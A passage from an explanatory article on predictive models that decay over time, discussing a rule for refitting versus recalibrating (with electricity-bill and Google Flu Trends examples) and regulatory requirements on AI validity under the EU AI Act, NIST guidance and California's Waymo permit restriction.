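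The financial results are less clear. Hoffman and colleagues report total errors in the electricity bill of about $0.4 million for refitting and $0.8 million for recalibrating. But the actual bill was $33.3 million, and they estimated it at $33.9 million with refitting and $32.9 million with recalibrating, so the recalibrated estimate was slightly closer.

The second example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches. Google launched it in 2008 and hardly updated it. The system later estimated twice the true number of cases, and Google abandoned it in 2015. With data up to 2008, the rule favoured refitting only for users who didn't mind ambiguity. With data up to 2009, it favoured refitting and recalibrating for about equal shares of preferences, and by 2011 it favoured refitting for almost all of them.

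This suggests the rule could have given a useful warning before the worst failures. However, Hoffman and colleagues had to invent the costs, and they did not test whether refitting the flu model would have improved it. The rule assumes that a new model will be as accurate as the old one once was. That is doubtful here, since Google reported 86 changes to its search algorithm in June and July 2012 alone. The rule also predicts future decay from past decay, so it can respond to a sudden change, such as the grid connection, only after it has begun to affect the data.

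### What regulators ask

Laws and standards increasingly require evidence about the conditions of use, not just a test score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) summarises two leading examples, one of which is the European Union's AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act sets requirements for testing, accuracy and robustness, for the quality of data for the context of use, and for what developers must tell the organisations that deploy their systems. It also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure.

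Under a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, developers show that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it. The agency's guidance recommends documenting assumptions and responding when someone uses the system outside the conditions it was validated for.

Mukundan and colleagues go further and propose a "Validity Case" for each claim that an institution uses to justify decisions about people. The institution would state the claim, give its evidence, and explain which people, settings and periods the evidence covers. It would also specify what happens if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the permitted use, withdrawing the claim or reviewing past decisions. California's order against Waymo similarly narrowed the permitted use by removing freeways from the permit but leaving city streets. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has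 fixed the problem.

Regulators can enforce such limits only if they receive the right data. IIHS points out that American rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Regulators therefore can't calculate a crash rate for any other company.
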